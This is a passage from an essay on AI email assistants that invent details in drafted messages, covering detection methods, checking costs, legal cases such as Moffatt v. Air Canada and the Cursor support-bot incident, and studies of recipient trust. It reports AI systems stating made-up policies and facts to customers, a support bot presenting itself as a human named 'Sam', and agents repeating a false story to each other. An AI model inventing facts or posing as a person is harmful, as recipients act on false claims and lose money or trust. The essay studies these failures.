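
*Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) describes a program that checks output word by word. It hides words in the output and tries to predict them from the source alone. It treats words it can't predict as unsupported and links the others to the passages that support them. The links could help a sender a lot, since a phrase without one needs a second look. But the method may miss common guesses such as "30-minute", just as comparing several drafts does, because the program could confidently predict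 them from a request that doesn't mention them. No one seems to have tested this on email.

Showing people outside evidence can also help. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), participants detected hallucinations better when they saw web search results next to the model's answer. They also thought less of the system, because they now knew it made mistakes. A design that exposes errors may therefore get worse reviews, which gives developers a reason not to build it. Users would presumably also think less of an email assistant that highlighted its own guesses.

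### Seconds saved and seconds spent

People use these assistants to save time, and every question or check reduces the time saved. In *Content-Driven Local Response*, a full draft saved about 70 seconds per reply compared with typing by hand, while the sentence-by-sentence method saved only about 15. If reading and answering a question takes 10 seconds, seven questions would use up all the time a full draft saves.

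Whether a particular check is worthwhile depends on what a mistake would cost. Let $p$ be the probability that a detail is wrong, $d$ the probability that the check catches it if so, $L$ the time that an uncaught mistake would waste, and $c$ the time the check takes. The check saves time on average if

$$p\,d\,L > c.$$

Suppose "Tuesday at 2 pm" has a 40% chance of being a time the sender doesn't want, and sorting it out with Dana afterwards would take five minutes. A direct question about the time catches nearly every such mistake, so it saves about 0.4 × 300 = 120 seconds for the 10 it costs. A general reminder to check the draft does much worse. If people miss two thirds of the errors, as the physicians did, the saving falls to about 40 seconds, and rereading the whole email may take half of that. (These numbers are only illustrative, and a mistake can cost more than time.)

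It is hard to justify asking the sender even a quick question about "30-minute", the client call or last month's conversation, because the assistant can leave them out. In this email, only the new time is worth asking about, and even that can wait if the sender is happy to let Dana choose.

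## What invented details do to recipients and senders

When a sender misses an invented detail, the recipient usually knows less about it than the sender did. In the best-documented case involving email, the software answered customers automatically, so no person reviewed the message.

### One device per subscription

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool from the startup Anysphere, noticed that the software logged them out whenever they switched between computers. One user asked customer support about it and received an email from "Sam". According to eWeek, the email said that Cursor works with "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that no such policy existed and that an AI system, not a person named Sam, had written the reply.

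The explanation was convincing partly because the problem was real. Customers could see the logouts, which a security rule would explain, but they couldn't see the company's actual rules. The client call in the message to Dana is convincing for the same reason, since she can confirm that the meeting is off but not why. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) points out that a made-up policy looks real to a customer who gets it through the company's support channel.

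According to the blog aiglobaltech (2025), the user posted the answer on Reddit, where others took it as official confirmation of a new policy. Some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a cofounder, then wrote on Reddit that the email was an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot", apologized for the confusion, and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out.

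It is unclear how many customers left because of the invented policy, since some may have left over the logouts themselves. Others may have resented getting a reply from software with a person's name, which Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, counted among the company's mistakes.

### Who answers for the message

The best-known ruling on this question concerns a website chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused the refund.

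Moffatt had also phoned the airline that day to ask how big the discount would be. Nothing in the evidence suggests the employee mentioned the timing rule. So even a customer careful enough to check the price didn't learn that the more important detail was wrong.

The case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot.

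Moffatt won on a claim of *negligent misrepresentation*, which has five parts. The company must owe the customer a duty of care, its statement must be untrue or misleading, and it must have made the statement carelessly. The customer must also have relied on the statement reasonably and lost something as a result. Air Canada disputed that Moffatt's reliance was reasonable by pointing to the correct page, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. Two bereavement fares would have cost $979.48, which was $650.88 less than Moffatt had paid, so Rivers awarded that difference plus interest and fees.

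Business Law Today notes that this wasn't a court decision. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the wrong answer may have come from an outdated script instead of a language model. The tribunal's reasoning would still apply just as well to a support email like Sam's. That reasoning would seldom help someone in Dana's position, because Air Canada's duty of care arose from selling Moffatt a service. Dana would also have to show that the false excuse caused her a loss.

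People who rely on a chatbot for their own correspondence have fared worse. The Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address* describes a 2026 case in which an Australian company wanted to challenge the seizure of $80,000 worth of imported fireworks. The company asked ChatGPT how to apply, and ChatGPT gave it an email address that didn't exist. It sent its application there a day before the deadline, and even an application with no errors could not have been delivered. The commissioner refused to accept the application or allow more time. The fireworks will be destroyed, which may cost the company more than $100,000.

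Moffatt recovered money because the chatbot belonged to the airline, whereas Inland Fireworks bore the loss because it had chosen the tool itself. Similarly, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reports that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers who filed AI-invented citations for failing to verify their work.

Some British politicians accept the same responsibility for letters to constituents. Mike Reader, an MP who receives over 500 emails a week, defends using AI as long as "a human always has the final say on what goes out the door". Charlotte Nichols, another MP, doubts that having staff check everything would save any work, according to PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI*. Whoever has the final say is to blame for a mistake, but won't necessarily notice it. The physicians in the earlier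 simulation also had the final say and missed two thirds of the errors.

Developers arguably share responsibility too. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report from the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, argues that developers can pass liability too freely to the organizations that use their systems. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent harm. For email, that would divide responsibility between developers and senders, because a developer can train a model not to supply reasons of its own, but only the sender can tell whether a particular reason is true.

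### Trust in senders who seem to use AI

Most experiments on recipients' trust examine what people think of a sender who used AI, whether or not the message contains mistakes. Cardon and Coman (2025) showed 1,100 professionals a congratulatory email. According to USC Marshall, Cardon's business school, the researchers highlighted the passages that AI had written or edited. Euronews (2025) reports that each participant saw one email at random, with a low, medium or high level of AI assistance, and was told that either they or their supervisor had written it.

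Participants generally found the AI-assisted emails professional and effective. They thought less of supervisors who relied heavily on AI, and only 40% to 52% rated such a supervisor's sincerity favorably, according to Asianet Newsable. Some also questioned the competence of a manager who needed help with a simple email, although PsyPost reports that they were more lenient about their own use of AI.

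Other experiments have had mixed results. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found an "AI penalty" in a pre-registered experiment with 547 people, both for messages written entirely by AI and for those AI had only helped write. But *Perceptions of Professionalism and Authenticity in AI-Assisted Writing*, an earlier study of 887 working adults by Coman and Cardon, found that people viewed AI-generated messages favorably whether or not they knew AI was involved. These findings are compatible if people can like a message while thinking less of its sender.

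Liu and colleagues (2022) tested emails with three stated levels of AI involvement: none, partial and complete. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) reports that trust fell as the stated level rose, though its own finding for text messages was different, as its title indicates. *Content-Driven Local Response* adds that participants' reactions to the emails in Liu's study didn't always match their stated opinions about AI.

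The penalty may also depend on what other senders do. In a 2019 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues on Airbnb host profiles, readers trusted profiles labelled AI-written less when these appeared alongside profiles labelled human-written. When every profile had the AI label, readers trusted them about as much as when none did. If email works the same way, recipients may mind AI drafts less as they become normal.

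These studies can't show how invented details affect trust, because a congratulatory message may contain no claims that could be false. People can object to the use of AI even in an entirely accurate message. Stoian's *Ironia OpenAI* (October 2026) reported that AI had written the email in which OpenAI told Australian officials that one of its agents had accessed government data. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* objected to the email's tone.

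Readers who don't know that AI was used can react in the opposite way. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to give their views on political propositions as a rating from 0 to 100, some bullet points and a full paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then used one of these to write a new paragraph, which the person could edit until it reflected their opinion.

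When the model received only the rating, it had to supply all the reasons itself. The writers could have replaced these reasons with their own, which they had just written down, but they edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs overall and under 30% for every kind of input. A pop-up warning that AI tends to distort opinions didn't make people edit more. Writers preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it expressed their opinion better. Some may have adopted the model's reasons after reading them, much as a sender can decide that Tuesday at 2 pm is a good time after seeing it in a draft.

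A separate group of readers, who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI, rated the AI-assisted writers as more confident (by 7.8 points out of 100) and their paragraphs as more informative (by 23.4 points). In further tests with 8,798 readers, larger distortions were associated with greater trust in the writer and more persuasion. These tests used political opinions rather than emails about meetings, but an invented reason may well make an email more convincing too.

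Hohenstein and colleagues found a similar split when they studied suggested replies in conversations (*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, 2023). Using the suggestions made people seem more cooperative to their partners, but partners who suspected someone of using them rated that person worse.

### When the recipient finds the mistake

A recipient who catches a false detail in an email has a different reason to distrust the sender than one who only suspects that AI wrote it. No published experiment appears to have measured how much catching such a detail damages that trust.

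*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), the closest study, examined human advisors who made mistakes while an AI assistant intervened proactively, reactively or not at all. Mistakes lowered people's trust in the advisor and their willingness to use the advisor again, but how the AI intervened made no significant difference. So "the AI wrote that" may be a poor excuse for a false statement in an email. However, the AI in this experiment helped correct mistakes, and recipients may judge a sender differently when the AI made the mistake.

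*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked users how hallucinations had affected their trust in language models. Of these users, 49% reported no change, 20% a small drop and 31% a significant loss. They were judging a tool they had chosen to use, whereas Dana never chose the assistant and would probably blame her colleague.

Some anecdotes from outside the laboratory describe senders losing credibility. Couch-Friedman (2026), a consumer advocate for travelers, reports in *Using AI to write complaint letters?* that travelers' AI-written complaints sometimes cite laws that don't exist and usually demand far too much money by a fixed deadline. She says companies often ignore such letters, and some travelers risk ending up on a company's blacklist. An airline's lawyers can presumably spot a nonexistent law quickly, and it gives them a reason to dismiss the whole complaint,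 even if the passenger has a valid claim. But the letters were also aggressive, and Couch-Friedman sees mainly the disputes that went badly, so her account doesn't show how much harm the invented laws did by themselves.

An experiment could separate these effects fairly easily. Researchers could give everyone the same email, which gives a reason for moving a meeting, and tell half of them that AI drafted it. Some readers in each half would later learn that the reason was false. Comparing the four groups would show how much harm the AI label and the false reason each do, and whether readers forgive a false reason more readily when they know AI drafted the email. A useful fifth group would learn that the sender made up the reason without AI.

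Recipients will discover some kinds of invention more often than others, as the patio and the Facebook post in LaMPost's rewrites showed. A wrong meeting length could damage Dana's trust straight away. If she believes the invented detail about the client call, she will be misinformed without losing trust.

### From one inbox into the records

Recipients normally assume that people know their own reasons and history. Dana could ask whether there was a client call, but this would sound like an accusation, and her colleague is the only person likely to know the answer. Rivers thought it reasonable to rely on an airline's account of its own rules even though a linked page had the correct version. It is at least as reasonable to rely on a colleague's account of what they did on Thursday, when there is no such page to check.

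According to Blanchard and colleagues, people seldom question whether a statement is true during cooperative communication unless something prompts them to. They compared 18 studies of people using AI advice, of which two examined skepticism, six examined verification, and ten looked only at whether people relied on the answer. General warnings that AI can make mistakes had weak and inconsistent effects. Citing sources worked better, probably because it makes checking easier, but an email has no source to cite for something its sender has told nobody.

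The participants in those studies knew they were using AI, or at least a chatbot or a search tool. Someone reading a colleague's email may not know that AI was involved, so they may check even less, but nobody has measured this directly.

An invented detail has to pass through several steps before it becomes part of the record, and the evidence gets thinner along the way.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
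| The assistant invents a detail | Documented in tests and real drafts |
| The sender leaves it in | Documented in simulations; the rate for ordinary email is unknown |
| The recipient believes it | Documented for company rules; inferred for private reasons |
| The recipient passes it on | Documented for Cursor's supposed policy |
| People later use the stored email as a record | Inferred for invented details |
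| The detail enters a contract | Inferred |
| Another AI system repeats it | Documented among the AI Village's agents; inferred for ordinary mailboxes |

A false AI statement about somebody can spread even when a public record contradicts it. In December 2025, the British MP Justin Madders told the House of Commons about a claim that he had spoken and voted for digital ID in a Westminster Hall debate. MPs don't usually vote there, and at the time he was in the main chamber, speaking about another bill. He traced the claim to Google's AI (Parallel Parliament, 2025). People had repeated it as fact although the official record contradicted it. Madders could at least put his correction in the same record, but when an AI-written email invents a reason why someone missed a meeting, there is no official record to check or correct.

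The later steps are plausible because email programs keep copies of messages. The message to Dana sits in two mailboxes, and each reply may quote it again. If the sender notices the invented call a month later, deleting their own copy won't change hers. By then the email may also be the best evidence anyone has of what happened. A note written at the time is usually better evidence than a memory from a year later, but only if the writer was recording something they knew.

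Suppose Thursday's meeting was really Dana's performance review, and she later disputes a dismissal by saying that nobody warned her about her work. An email calling the meeting a "catch-up" would support her claim, even though a model supplied the word without any information about the meeting. Her employer's lawyers could explain this if somebody still remembered using an assistant and could prove it.

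An invented detail could affect a contract if it specified a term such as price. If an assistant adds "at the same price as last year" to a reply about a new order, the customer may copy those words into the purchase order. Both companies could then treat the invented price as agreed until someone sent an invoice. There appears to be no published case of this, but it would only require the sender and the customer to both overlook the added phrase.

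AI summaries could spread the detail further. If Dana's assistant later summarizes her dealings with this colleague, it may report that the colleague put a client first, without quoting the email or indicating that a model supplied the reason. A reader would have to open the email to find the source of the claim, and would find only the invented reason there. No one has documented this in ordinary mailboxes, though the AI Village's agents did something similar when they passed the false story about Heifer to each other.

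### Polite fictions

Someone could reasonably object that people have always written "I'm so sorry" without feeling very sorry, and invented prior engagements to get out of dinner. On this view, an assistant that adds a client call does what a tactful secretary would have done, and Dana is no worse off than if a person had told her a white lie.

This is a fair description of the courtesies and probably of many other additions. If Dana only needs to know that Thursday is off, it hardly matters to her whether the stated reason was a client or a dentist. Most unsupported details may well do no harm, although nobody has counted. News reports can't settle the question, because they don't cover harmless additions such as an unnecessary "hope you had a good weekend".

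The cases that did make the news involved a security rule, a refund deadline and an address for legal documents. Unlike polite fictions, these details were specific enough to use, so the people who received them acted on them and lost money or a legal remedy, or cancelled a service. A detail doesn't need to be long or sound important to have this effect; the wrong address was presumably very short.

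Someone who tells a white lie also knows what they made up. They can choose an excuse that Dana won't easily disprove, such as a client call, and will remember not to mention the hospital next week. A sender who skimmed the AI's draft may not know that it contains an invented call. When Dana asks how the call went, the sender may answer "What call?", and she will reasonably conclude that they lied to her and forgot.

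Even harmless padding, such as a gracious sentence in an apology, may do the sender little good if Dana suspects that an assistant added it. Part of the point of an apology is that somebody took the trouble to write it. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), which used scenarios with apologies and messages of blame, found that an AI label makes a message weaker evidence of its sender's character.

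The objection does not apply to commitments. Dana can ignore "I'm so sorry" and may forget the client call by lunchtime, but if she accepts the new time, she will be waiting at 2 pm on Tuesday.
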